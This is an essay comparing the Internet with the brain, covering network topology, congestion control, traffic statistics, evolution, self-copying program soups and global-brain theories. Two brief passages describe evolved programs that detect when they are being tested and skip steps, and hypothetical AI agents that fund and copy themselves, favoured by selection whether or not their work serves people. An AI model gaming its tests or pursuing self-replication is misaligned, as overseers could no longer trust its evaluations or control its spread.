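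Barabási and Albert explained the pattern by preferential attachment, in which each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. If each new node adds *m* links, a network of *t* nodes has about *mt* links and 2*mt* link ends. A node with *k* links therefore gains, on average, *m* × *k*/(2*mt*) = *k*/(2*t*) links when the next node joins, so its number of links grows with the square root of the size of the network. A node that joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size has about ten times as many links as a new node, and one node in a hundred is at least that old. By the same reasoning, one node in ten thousand has a hundred times as many links. The share of nodes with more than *k* links falls as 1/*k*², and the share with exactly *k* links as 1/*k*³.

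This is a plausible account of the Web, because people mostly link to pages they have already come across. Researchers soon also applied it to the physical Internet. Scale-free networks of this type survive random failures, because most nodes matter little, but they break into pieces if an attacker removes the hubs. This supposed weakness became known as the Internet's Achilles' heel.

In 2009 Willinger, Alderson and Doyle traced that claim back to its data in *Mathematics and the Internet*. The data came from traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses packets pass on their way to a destination. One router can have several addresses, so it can appear in the data as several routers. Some networks also hide their internal structure, so traceroute reports a whole network, perhaps spanning a continent, as a single node with a huge number of links. Jean-Jacques Pansiot and Dominique Grad, who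 had collected the original data for another purpose, described many of these problems, but later researchers mostly ignored the warning.

Willinger and colleagues also argued that putting hubs in the middle of the Internet would be poor engineering. A router can process only a limited number of packets per second, so it can serve a few fast connections or many slow ones. Companies therefore put their highly connected routers at the edges, where each one gathers traffic from many slow customer lines, and build the core from fast routers with few connections. Willinger and colleagues constructed a small model network this way, with the same number of nodes and links, and the same distribution of links per node, as a scale-free network. Destroying a hub in this model cuts off only the customers nearby, so how a network will fail cannot be predicted from the distribution of links per node alone.

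Their objection removes one likeness to the brain but suggests a better one, which is that long connections need more resources in both networks. In the cortex, they take up space and use energy. Sejnowski notes that they fill about 44 per cent of its volume, and that across mammals their volume grows as the 4/3 power of the volume of grey matter, where the cell bodies lie. A brain with eight times the grey matter therefore needs about sixteen times the long-distance wiring. These demands push both networks towards many short links and few long ones. The likeness is not specific to brains and the Internet, however, because a national postal service also sorts letters locally and moves them in bulk between cities for the same reason.

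Some network scientists doubt that scale-free networks are common. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) fitted power laws to 928 network data sets and compared the fits with those of four other curves. Only 4 per cent of the data sets met the strictest standard, and 49 per cent failed even the loosest. For 88 per cent, a log-normal curve, which is also heavily skewed but has no constant ratio, fitted at least as well as the power law. *Scarcity of scale-free topology is universal across biochemical networks* applied the same tests to networks of reactions in living things, and only about 6 per cent passed the basic test of fit.

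Ivan Voitalov and colleagues disagreed. In *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, they allowed the nodes with few links to depart from the power law and found that scale-free networks were not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) describes a different test, which many networks passed. The test uses small random samples of each network to separate the effects of its limited size from its underlying shape.

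Part of the disagreement is about definitions, and part comes from the difficulty of measuring the exponent. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted the collection that Broido and Clauset used. The fitting procedure chooses a cutoff and considers only nodes above it, but many nodes have the same number of links as the cutoff. In 9.9 per cent of the fits, including or excluding these tied nodes moved the exponent across the boundary that determines whether the variance in links per node stays finite as the network grows. Standard theories of epidemic spread give very different results in the two cases.

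Broido and Clauset point out that preferential attachment is only one of several processes that produce scale-free networks, so the distribution of links is weak evidence about which process formed the network. Better statistics would therefore not settle whether the Internet grew as a brain does.

### Congestion and accidental rhythms

In October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The cause was a rule that every computer was following correctly. A sender that received no acknowledgement of a packet within a set time assumed that the packet was lost and sent it again. If the set time is one second and the queue at a busy router grows until packets need three seconds to get through, the sender transmits every packet three times before the acknowledgement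 arrives, so two thirds of the traffic is duplicates. The duplicates lengthen the queue, which produces more duplicates.

No single computer could have collapsed in this way, so the collapse was an emergent phenomenon. John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, had already described the loop in 1984 and warned that a network could remain stuck in it. Van Jacobson of the Berkeley laboratory and Michael Karels responded with new rules for senders. A timeline by the American Statistical Association lists one of these rules, "slow start", as their remedy. Under this rule, a sender begins with very little data and doubles the amount with every round of acknowledgements until it detects the route's limit.

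A few years later, Jacobson and Sally Floyd investigated bursts of packet loss that occurred every 90 seconds on the route between Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Routers of that time sent one another routing updates at regular intervals, and some could not forward packets while they processed the updates. The losses became noticeable only because many routers were sending updates at the same moment, though no one had programmed them to synchronize.

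Suppose each router waits 30 seconds between messages, takes a tenth of a second to process a message, and restarts its timer only when it has finished processing. A router on its own then sends a message every 30.1 seconds. If two routers send at nearly the same moment, each must process both messages, so they restart their timers together and now send every 30.2 seconds. A third router, still sending every 30.1 seconds, gains a tenth of a second on the pair in each cycle and joins them within about two and a half hours. The three then send every 30.3 seconds, so the next router catches up twice as fast.

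Floyd and Jacobson showed that a router leaves the group if its waiting time has enough random variation. They recommended choosing each wait from anywhere between half and one and a half times the usual interval.

Neurons synchronise as well, and Sejnowski thinks distant parts of the cortex communicate this way. He cites recordings by Robert Desimone and colleagues from monkeys trained to attend to a target. When a monkey attended to the target, the neurons in its visual cortex that represented it fired more closely in step with a local rhythm of 30 to 80 cycles per second. This probably gives their signals more influence on the neurons that receive them. On the Internet, synchronised messages disrupted traffic, and engineers used randomness to eliminate them. A search for synchrony would find it in both systems but would not show that it helps the brain and harms the Internet.

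The daily rhythm that Sejnowski noticed also has different causes in the brain and the Internet. People who live for weeks without clocks or daylight keep sleeping and waking on a cycle of slightly more than 24 hours, because a small group of cells in the brain generates it. Internet traffic rises in the morning because its users get up, and the rhythm would disappear if they all stayed awake.

Kelly also cited distributed denial-of-service attacks as evidence of autonomy. In these attacks, up to a million computers flood one target with requests, often without their owners' knowledge. But by his own description, a master computer controls the flood, so the attacks show what one person can do with many machines.

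### Bursts at every scale

Kelly's more serious evidence comes from traffic statistics. On the old telephone network, calls started independently and mostly ended within minutes, so the load looked smoother when engineers averaged it over longer periods. Data traffic does not smooth out this way. Will Leland, Murad Taqqu, Walter Willinger and Daniel Wilson analysed records from the local network at Bellcore, a telephone research company, and found that a plot of the traffic over hours had the same kind of bursts as a plot over seconds, a pattern mathematicians call self-similar.

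The Hurst parameter, *H*, measures how persistent the bursts are. If one averages the traffic over *m* successive intervals, the variance of the average falls as *m* to the power 2*H* − 2. For telephone calls, *H* is ½, so the variance falls as 1/*m*. As *H* approaches 1, averaging barely reduces the variance.

Kelly treated the change from smooth to self-similar traffic as possible evidence of "an elevated degree of autonomy". He reasoned that such patterns usually come from feedback between a system's parts, and that the Internet has plenty of feedback because senders slow down when they detect congestion. He added that researchers had found other signs of self-governing systems in the traffic, including sensitivity to small initial differences, but admitted that one should not yet make too much of this evidence.

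File sizes provide a simpler explanation. Most files are small, but a few are very large, and the share of files larger than *x* falls roughly as 1/*x*ᵃ, with *a* between 1 and 2. In 1997 Taqqu, Willinger and Robert Sherman proved that if many independent sources alternate between sending and silence, and the lengths of their transmissions follow this law, the combined traffic is self-similar with *H* = (3 − *a*)/2.

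With *a* = 1.2, *H* is (3 − 1.2)/2 = 0.9. The variance of the average then falls as *m* to the power −0.2, so averaging over 100 intervals divides it by only about 2.5, compared with 100 for telephone calls. The variance falls this slowly because a few very long transfers last through the whole averaging period. If file sizes follow the law exactly from the smallest size upwards, about one file in 4,000 is more than a thousand times the smallest size, but these files contain a quarter of the data.

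Mark Crovella and Azer Bestavros of Boston University tested the explanation on Web traffic in the mid-1990s. Transmission times followed the law with *a* at about 1.2. The measured *H* was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, lower than the formula gives. This is not surprising, because the proof applies to an ideal limit with a very large number of sources.

The sources in the proof never react to one another, so self-similar traffic would appear even on a network with no feedback, provided that people sent files of very unequal size. Feedback from congestion does shape the bursts over periods of less than about a second, but it is not needed for the pattern over minutes and hours that Kelly had in mind. His prediction of more scale-invariant patterns would come true if people exchanged more large video files. Leland and his colleagues found the pattern inside one company's offices, so if it were a sign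 of autonomy, that office network would be autonomous too.

### The closest match

The best-supported similarity between the Internet and the brain is how each adjusts to feedback. A sender that follows Jacobson's congestion rules raises its rate by a small fixed amount when packets arrive safely and halves it when a packet is lost. Engineers call this rule additive-increase, multiplicative-decrease.

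Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 10 packets per second, and they start at 1 and 7. Each adds 1 per round, so they reach 2 and 8, which fills the link, and then 3 and 9, which overloads it. Both then halve their rates, to 1.5 and 4.5. Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them at 6, and halving both cuts it to 3. After the next overload they drop to 2.25 and 3.75, and their rates keep getting closer to equal. If they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would stay at 6. If they multiplied to raise their rates as well as to lower them, the faster sender would always be seven times as fast.

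Jonathan Suen and Saket Navlakha connected this rule with synapses in *Using inspiration from synaptic plasticity rules to optimize traffic flow* (2016), which treats the strengthening and weakening of synapses as a method for controlling network traffic. Navlakha told the Salk Institute (2017) that finding a similar rule in the brain "may not be just a coincidence".

*A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* (Suen and Navlakha, 2022) gives the clearest biological case. A fruit fly has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and any one smell makes about 100 of them fire. The Kenyon cells connect to an output neuron that responds strongly to unfamiliar smells. After a smell arrives, the synapses of the cells that fired weaken by a constant proportion, while all the other synapses strengthen by a small constant amount. So the fly gets used to a smell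 quickly, and the smell becomes novel again slowly. This description comes from a reanalysis of one laboratory's recordings.

Other synapses follow other rules. If a neuron fires too often, all its incoming synapses shrink by the same factor. For example, strengths of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 might become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If it fires too rarely, they all grow by the same factor. This keeps the neuron's activity steady while preserving the differences it has learned. When the change in a synapse's strength depends on the timing of two neurons' firing, the evidence points to a mixture of adding and multiplying. Suen and Navlakha say researchers still have to work out how these rules operate together.

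Bacteria provide a match that doesn't involve thinking. In many species, each cell grows by a fixed volume and then divides in two. If cells of sizes 10 and 1 each add 4 per generation, their descendants are close in size after four generations, at 4.38 and 3.81. Suen and Navlakha also compare more detailed features, such as reacting to delay, stopping after a long silence and starting slowly. The Internet's rules share all three with the foraging of harvester ants and none with the fly's synapses, although ant colonies both raise and lower their foraging by multiplication.

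Suen and Navlakha attribute the overlap to the problem these systems face. Many users draw on a limited resource, no user knows its size or how many others there are, and each learns only whether its last attempt succeeded. Users can raise and lower their rates by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion. Of the four combinations, only additive increase with multiplicative decrease leads cooperating users to full use of the resource and equal shares. The proof assumes simplified conditions. On the real Internet, senders with short round trips raise their rates faster, and a user who opens ten connections gets ten shares. Many computers have also switched to a variant called CUBIC, which raises the rate along a curve.

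The rule has different effects in the two systems because it adjusts different things. In the fly, it adjusts the strength of a synapse, which is a record of what the animal has smelled. On the Internet, it adjusts a sender's rate for a single transfer, and that rate is usually lost when the transfer ends. Woodford points out in *The Internet and the Brain* that the Internet's links have no learned weights and that the network carries data the same way whatever the data mean.

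### When a shared pattern shows a shared cause

A pattern is weaker evidence for a cause the more often it occurs without that cause. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a network does or does not process information as a brain does, and then learns that it is a small world. If every brain-like network is a small world, but so are 95 per cent of the others, the probability that this one is brain-like rises from 50 per cent to about 51. If only 5 per cent of the others were small worlds, it would rise to about 95 per cent. A long list of similarities adds little if each is as common as short paths or skewed file sizes, and similarities that follow from one another, such as hubs and short paths, should not count twice.

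Researchers can learn more by changing the supposed cause. Floyd and Jacobson's explanation for synchronised routers implied that randomising the timers would remove the synchrony, and it did. One could test Kelly's reading of traffic similarly, by simulating a network without feedback, though the proof about independent sources already shows that the bursts would remain.

The fly's synapses and the Internet's senders can resemble each other without sharing an origin or a purpose. Jacobson did not copy the fly, and the two systems have no common ancestor. Their resemblance comes from the arithmetic of adding and halving, so only conclusions that follow from this arithmetic carry over from one to the other. It implies that unequal synapses will become more equal where the rule applies, and will keep their ratios where a neuron scales all its inputs together. It implies nothing about understanding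 or awareness.

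## Whether networks change by evolution, by growth or by learning

Sejnowski thought that the Internet had grown more by evolution than by engineering. "Neural evolution" can mean three different processes, all of which shape the brain of a young male zebra finch. Over millions of years, natural selection gave finches a set of brain areas for learning song. In each male, those areas grow and connect, guided by the genes he inherited. During his first three months he listens to an adult, usually his father, and his synapses change until his own song matches. What he learns does not enter his genes, so his sons will have to learn the song themselves.

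Evolution needs a population whose members reproduce, development needs an inherited programme, and learning needs a way for experience to change the connections that produce behaviour.

### From nerve nets to brains

*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* dates the first multicellular animals to more than 600 million years ago, and the first nervous systems probably to the late Ediacaran, which ended about 539 million years ago. Neurons inherited much of their machinery, including electrically excitable membranes, from earlier cells that were not neurons. In some animals, such as the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, the neurons form a mesh across the body called a nerve net. Flatworms, insects and vertebrates have brains.

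In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose that selection favoured central brains because they did existing jobs with less wiring. Connecting 20 organs directly to one another takes 190 links, while connecting each to a central hub takes 20. On their account, new abilities such as combining several senses evolved afterwards. Barron and colleagues describe three later changes: the looping circuits of insects, the parallel loops of vertebrates and octopuses, and the human brain's ability to reorganise its own processing. They offer this as a possible history, since brains do not fossilise.

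Energy matters because brains use so much of it. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Most mammals use only 3 to 4 per cent of their resting energy on the brain, while a human newborn uses about 87 per cent and a five-year-old 44 per cent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. An animal with a larger brain has less energy for everything else. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports this trade-off in female seaweed pipefish, where those with larger brains have less fat around their organs.

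Nervous systems do not always become more centralised, however. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe flatworm-like animals whose nervous systems are less condensed than those of their ancestors. They argue that a jellyfish's nerve net is a highly evolved way to control a swimming bell, and that a distributed system may survive damage better. Biologists also disagree about how many times brains evolved. Faltine-Gonzalez, Havrilak and Layden (2023), in *The brain regulatory program predates central nervous system evolution*, found that genes that mark out the regions of a brain also organise the nerve net of a sea anemone. The presence of these genes in two brains therefore does not prove that both descend from one ancestral brain.

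Internet companies have gathered much of their computing into large data centres, partly because it is cheaper. Data centres spread because companies compare costs and copy one another, whereas animals' nervous systems changed because animals that used fewer resources left more offspring. The comparison gives some reason to expect computing to become more concentrated where that saves money, but no reason to expect new mental abilities, which in animals took further selection over very many generations.

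### Growth without a parent

The Internet grew from four connected computers in 1969, which makes it look more like one developing brain than an evolving species. Neither the Internet nor a brain follows a complete wiring plan. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits each. Identifying one neuron among 90 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing a partner for each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

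Genes supply rules for how a brain grows. Neurons follow chemical signals, make more connections than they will keep, and lose many of them depending on how active they are. In a newborn mouse, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within about two weeks all but one withdraw. A link on the Web, by contrast, stops working when somebody deletes or moves the page it leads to, however many people were using it.

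The rules of brain development have also worked in every ancestor that lived to reproduce. An embryologist can predict what a mouse embryo will look like tomorrow because countless mice have already developed the same way. There was no earlier Internet to compare with this one, so nobody knows whether it has a mature form.

### One Internet and no population

If the Internet has no parent, offspring or rivals, natural selection cannot have shaped it as a whole. Biologists made the same objection to the Gaia hypothesis of a self-regulating biosphere. In 1981 the molecular biologist Ford Doolittle argued that such regulation could not evolve by natural selection. The next year, in *The Extended Phenotype*, Richard Dawkins wrote that selection would have required many rival planets, some of which regulated themselves badly and died, and that the successful ones would have had to reproduce. He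 also argued that if plants made oxygen for the good of the biosphere to their own detriment, a mutant that didn't would outbreed them.

Doolittle changed his mind about part of this in 2014, when he argued that selection can act through survival alone. Suppose a thousand planets have life, and on half of them it happens to keep the climate steady. If steady biospheres have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hundred million years and the others 50 per cent, then after a billion years about 174 of the 500 steady ones will remain, and probably none or one of the others. Nearly every survivor regulates its climate, though none has reproduced. The survivors also have more time to gain other features that help them last.

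This reply still needs many planets, or at least many separate trials. Life's survival is also weak evidence of regulation by itself, because anyone who can ask about the Earth's climate must live on a planet where life survived.

The Internet had rivals in the 1980s, including the French Minitel service, the university network BITNET and commercial services such as CompuServe. It outlasted or absorbed them, which is a kind of selection through persistence. But selecting one network from eight, for example, can determine at most three independent yes-or-no features, since 2³ is 8. Such selection might help explain why the surviving network is open to anyone who follows its rules, but it hardly explains how the network's thousands of parts came to work together.

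### Protocols, programs and firms

Millions of machines on the Internet run copies of the same protocols, the rules for exchanging data. These copies form populations, and each new version of a protocol keeps much of the old one. CUBIC, a rule for controlling congestion, could spread easily because a sender can adopt it without other machines doing so.

A protocol that works only when both ends have it is harder to introduce. Suppose a contact is worth 1 on the old protocol and 2 on the new one, and each user can run only one. If a share *x* of users have the new protocol, it is worth 2*x* to each user and the old one is worth 1 − *x*, so users benefit from switching only once *x* passes one third. Below that, selection removes the better protocol. Engineers published IPv6, a new addressing system, in 1998, and a large part of Internet traffic still used the old system more than 25 years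 later, although machines can run both.

Protocols thus vary, inherit and compete, but engineers produce the variants on purpose. They designed CUBIC because the older rule was slow to use the full capacity of fast, long-distance routes. Reasoning from natural selection can help predict which version will spread, but the next version depends on what engineers understand and want.

Malicious programs called worms are more like living things because they copy themselves. The worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988 reached thousands of computers within about a day. But its copies were all alike, so selection among them could not improve it, and people wrote the better worms that came later.

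In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a firm's routines act like genes. Profitable firms grow, and others imitate them. Few firms have anything like offspring, so selection acts mostly through growth and survival. Because there are many thousands of firms, differences in survival alone can change what a typical firm is like. The Internet cannot change this way because there is only one.

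### A web that learned from its readers

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. The Web of the 1990s had no such mechanism. Johan Bollen and Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, wrote in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996) that it "evolves, but does not adapt". So they built a small web that would change as people used it, and ran it twice for a few weeks in 1995, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web.

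The network had 150 pages, each titled with one of the most frequent English nouns. Each page listed ten other nouns, and visitors clicked on the one they associated most strongly with the title to go to that word's page. If none of the ten seemed right, they could ask for ten more. Every possible link had a strength, and each page showed its strongest links first. The strengths started as random numbers below 0.01, so the first lists were arbitrary.

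A link gained 1 each time somebody used it. If a visitor went from one word to a second and then to a third, such as from "mind" to "idea" to "knowledge", the link from the first to the third gained 0.5. In the second run, using a link also added 0.3 to the link in the opposite direction. Even the smallest of these bonuses was larger than any starting strength, so early visitors could quickly bring new words onto a page.

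Each run had more than 600 volunteers, who made about ten clicks each. At the start, the list for "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 4,200 clicks it began with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". In the second network, 83 of the 150 nouns fell into nine groups of closely linked words, such as "authority", "control", "influence" and "power". The groups in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, although Bollen and Heylighen cautioned that two runs are too few to show that such a web always develops in the same way.

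The web also had a fault they called the attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, who strengthened those links further. In the first run almost everyone ended up in one cluster of related words, and pages outside it had few visitors to learn from. The reverse links in the second run reduced the problem by leading some visitors out again.

Bollen and Heylighen later replaced the volunteers with a program that clicked according to a fixed map of associations (*Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*). They trained 20 networks with 3,000 clicks each. On average, the networks correlated at 0.79 with one another and at 0.82 with the map. The result shows that the rules can recover a set of associations from clicks. Because the map came from the original experiments, the result is not independent evidence that the associations match what people think.

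The experiment showed that simple local rules can organise a network that nobody designed in detail. But people who understood the words made every choice, and the web only recorded their choices. The web also had no goal, so it could not be wrong. It therefore did not meet its makers' own account of learning, in which knowledge guides behaviour and the effects of that behaviour correct the knowledge.

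Search engines and video sites now do something closer to this. They predict what a user will choose, compare the prediction with the actual click and adjust the system. Each company's system learns separately, for that company's purposes. The Web's own links still do not strengthen with use. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen noted that the Web learned only when the people who ran sites found related pages and linked to them.

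### Programs that copy themselves

Evolution can happen inside a computer without the Internet. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli put numbers in a row of cells and let each copy itself a distance equal to its own value, so that a 3 landed three cells to the right. Groups of numbers appeared that could reproduce only together, as did parasites that needed a host. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated his experiments and extended them to two dimensions in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Barricelli had built copying into the rules, whereas the ecologist Thomas Ray started his later system, Tierra, with a self-copying program he had written. That program's descendants also included parasites, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts.

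In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a "soup" with strings of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program, split it again and returned both halves. The programming language had only a few instructions, for moving along the string, changing or copying a byte, and jumping to another instruction. A running program could therefore overwrite its partner or itself. After millions of encounters, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over the soup, although the researchers had supplied no rule for copying strings and no goal.

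This happened even when the experimenters switched off random mutation. Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that this astonished him because he had expected mutation to be necessary. He thinks it supports the view that evolution works mainly through separate things combining and cooperating.

His own team has since weakened that reading. The 2024 experiment could detect self-copiers only once they had taken over. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-copying directly. In the test, a program runs beside random bytes, the result runs beside new random bytes, and after five rounds the team checks how much of the program has survived. This test let them compare the soup with random guessing.

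| Source of the programs | Programs tested for each self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful extra value counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Guessing was better than the soup at finding a self-copier once the bytes were drawn in suitable proportions. With the last mixture, it was still better when Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at each step, fewer than the soup changes. When they prevented the soup from building programs out of pieces it had already copied, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over. In this system, then, encounters between programs matter for spreading a copier but are not a particularly good way to find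 the first one. However, the best mixtures relied on people already knowing what a copier needs. Knierim and colleagues still think that recombination is important in biology, but they do not think these encounters are a good model of it.

Copiers appear because the odds of getting one, one in 29 million, are only a little worse than the odds of guessing three particular bytes, one in 256³ or about 17 million. A program that needed 20 particular bytes would turn up once in about 10⁴⁸ tries. The choice of language therefore matters a great deal. The 2024 study included a minimal language in which self-copiers can exist but did not arise. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* describes a system that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-copying.

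Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added problems for the programs to solve. They used about 524,000 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. Each program belonged to one of 32 groups, and each group had its own polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of an encounter from 30 to 100 per cent but did not itself cause the program to be copied. Programs that both copied themselves and solved problems evolved from random bytes.

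The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate but not copy, so the number of problems solved fell. Later a shorter copier took over. It used a single instruction to move a whole block of memory, and calculation recovered in the space this left free. Populations that worked on one hard problem in isolation made no progress. Programs solved the hard problems only when the groups had different problems and about one encounter in twenty could bring in a partner from anywhere in the population.

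The Internet lacks the soup's main condition, that any program can overwrite any other. Operating systems keep programs out of one another's memory, and computers do not normally run random bytes. Worms get past these barriers because people design them to.

### Selfish neurons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw a deeper difference between brains and computers. In a 2013 conversation published by the website Edge, and later in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that a neuron is a living cell, descended from single cells that had to fend for themselves, and that it must still obtain energy and stay useful to survive. A chip gets its electricity without having to do anything for it. Dennett thought that competition for work among neurons might explain how brain areas take on new tasks when they lose their usual input.

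Embryos provide good evidence that neurons compete. About half of a chick's motor neurons die before it hatches, but fewer died when Margaret Hollyday and Viktor Hamburger grafted an extra leg onto embryos in the 1970s. The extra muscle supported neurons that would otherwise have had no target. However, evolution has shaped this competition between "selfish" neurons to benefit the whole animal. Mature neurons do not divide, and they carry almost the same genes as the rest of the body, which reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm. A neuron that helped itself by harming the body would therefore make its own genes less likely to be passed on.

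The Z80 programs had something like needs. A program that could not copy itself lost its place, and Cicala and colleagues could also penalize programs for each step they used to solve a problem. Under this penalty, programs evolved to detect whether they were being tested or meeting a partner, and skipped unnecessary steps during the test. Dennett's contrast therefore describes how engineers usually build computers, not a limit on what computers can contain. The first programs to copy themselves reduced the number of problems solved, so self-interest did not automatically make the system cleverer.

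AI agents, programs built on AI models that take actions by themselves, can compete for customers or in markets. An agent's owner pays for its computing and decides whether to keep it running, so losing a sale does not in itself shut the agent down. If owners copy the agents that earn most, with small changes, and shut down the rest, the agents meet all three conditions for selection, with the owners acting as breeders. An agent that paid for its own computing and started its own copies would be much closer to a living cell. Among such agents, selection would favour those that earned enough to keep copying themselves, whether or not their work was useful to people.

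## Whether humanity and its machines are becoming a larger organism

Natural selection cannot have shaped the Internet as a whole, because there is only one. A broader claim is that humanity and its machines together form an organism, with the Internet as its nervous system.

People compared societies to organisms before computers existed. In 1860 the philosopher Herbert Spencer likened trade to the circulation of blood and telegraph wires to nerves, though he noted that a society, unlike an animal, has no single centre of feeling. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that scholars everywhere would keep up to date. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined a layer of thought forming around the Earth as people became more closely connected. Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain* popularised a similar idea in the early 1980s. Spencer's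 comparison had fallen into disrepute among scholars by then, but *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a wave of publications over the past two decades that revived it.

### Metasystem transitions and the global brain

*The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), by the cybernetician Valentin Turchin, proposed a mechanism by which such an organism could form. Turchin called it a metasystem transition, in which several systems of the same kind join together and a new mechanism arises that controls them all. Suppose fifty taxi drivers each cruise for their own passengers, and then a dispatcher starts to take all the calls and send the nearest free car. The dispatcher is the new control mechanism. Turchin also expected the controlled parts to multiply once a controller existed, and the taxi firm can now find work for more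 cars.

Turchin saw the history of life as a series of such steps. Nervous systems came to control movement, learning to control reflexes, thought to control learning, and culture to control thought. He expected people to integrate further, perhaps by connecting their nervous systems directly. But his definition is broad because it includes no condition on how the parts reproduce. The taxi firm meets it, although nobody thinks the drivers have become cells in a larger organism.

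Francis Heylighen, who had helped build the web of nouns that learned from its visitors, developed Turchin's idea into a model of global society. In *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007), he argues that people and machines are linked because they make one another. People use machines to build more machines and to feed and raise more people. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system that produces its own components autopoietic, and treated this self-production as the defining feature of life.

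In Heylighen's model, the market coordinates the parts. If a city runs short of bread, the price rises, bakers bake more, and the price falls as the shortage shrinks. No baker has to know about the shortage. The loop works like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference.

But a price reflects only what buyers and sellers care about. A factory owner whose smoke harms the neighbours has no reason to stop unless somebody makes the owner pay. Cells in an animal have a stronger reason to cooperate than people do, because they share nearly all their genes. Heylighen accepts this difference and calls people "genetically ambivalent" about society. He thinks human society is more like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone, than an ant colony.

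As transport and communication become cheaper, people can specialise more and trade over longer distances, which makes society more efficient and raises output. But disturbances also spread faster, and a more complicated economy takes more information to run. Heylighen concludes that society needs a stronger nervous system and that the computer network is becoming one, able to sense, learn, decide and act. He calls this network the global brain and expects it to increase individual freedom, because hierarchies decline as people and organisations become more autonomous.

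Heylighen predicted that the decades after 2007 would bring automatic delivery of goods, computers that defend themselves against intruders as a body does, and worldwide agreement on values and standards. Companies have since automated many warehouses and much of their defence against malicious software, but they would have done so to cut costs even if no larger organism were forming. Agreement on values would have been better evidence of one, but it has not appeared.

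### The criteria for a major transition

Biologists use stricter tests for a new kind of organism. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight turning points, from the first enclosed groups of replicating molecules to human societies with language. They looked for three features across these events. Units that had reproduced by themselves could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, the parts divided the labour, and information passed between generations in a new way. Few of the eight events show all three features clearly.

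People can still reproduce independently, but they have become more dependent on society. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, points out that a few members of a hunter-gatherer band could leave and found a new one, because most of them had most of the skills they needed. Once cities arose in Mesopotamia about 5,800 years ago, hardly any small group could do this. Carmel proposes, as a hypothesis that needs more testing, that humanity is undergoing a transition like the one that joined cells into animals.

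Dependence alone does not produce a new organism. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them cannot reproduce without each other, but they do not share a line of descent, because a young female wasp flies to whichever suitable fig tree she finds. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They now share a line of descent with the cell, because a child gets them in the same egg as its mother's genes.

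Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, makes a similar objection to Carmel. The members of a society may come to depend on one another completely while the society itself never reproduces. An ant colony produces new colonies, and most of its workers leave reproduction to the queen. Human societies have no such reproductive caste and rarely have anything like offspring. Nejad Kourki builds on an argument by the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes selection through stability, growth and reproduction. McShea thinks only selection through reproduction produces the complex adaptations of a true organism, and that human societies probably evolve mainly through the other two.

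Heylighen replies that reproduction is not essential to life, since a childless aunt is still alive. He adds that Britain's former colonies resemble the offshoots of a vine. But the aunt's heart and eyes work because countless ancestors did reproduce, and global society has no such ancestry. Heylighen also holds that only global society fully produces its own components, because every country depends on things made elsewhere. On that view there is only one such organism and, like the Internet, it has no rivals.

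Machines have never reproduced independently, so they could not lose that ability by becoming part of a larger organism. Factories make chips, and a program can copy itself only onto a computer that somebody has built.

Human societies do better on division of labour. Carmel counts two to four roles in early bands, more than ten crafts and professions in the first city-states, and over sixty in Egypt about 3,900 years ago. The Roman Empire had several hundred, and a current American list has 5,412. Over the same period, the largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Carmel's size curve could only rise because he followed only the largest society of each period and ignored declines, but the growth is far too great for this method to explain.

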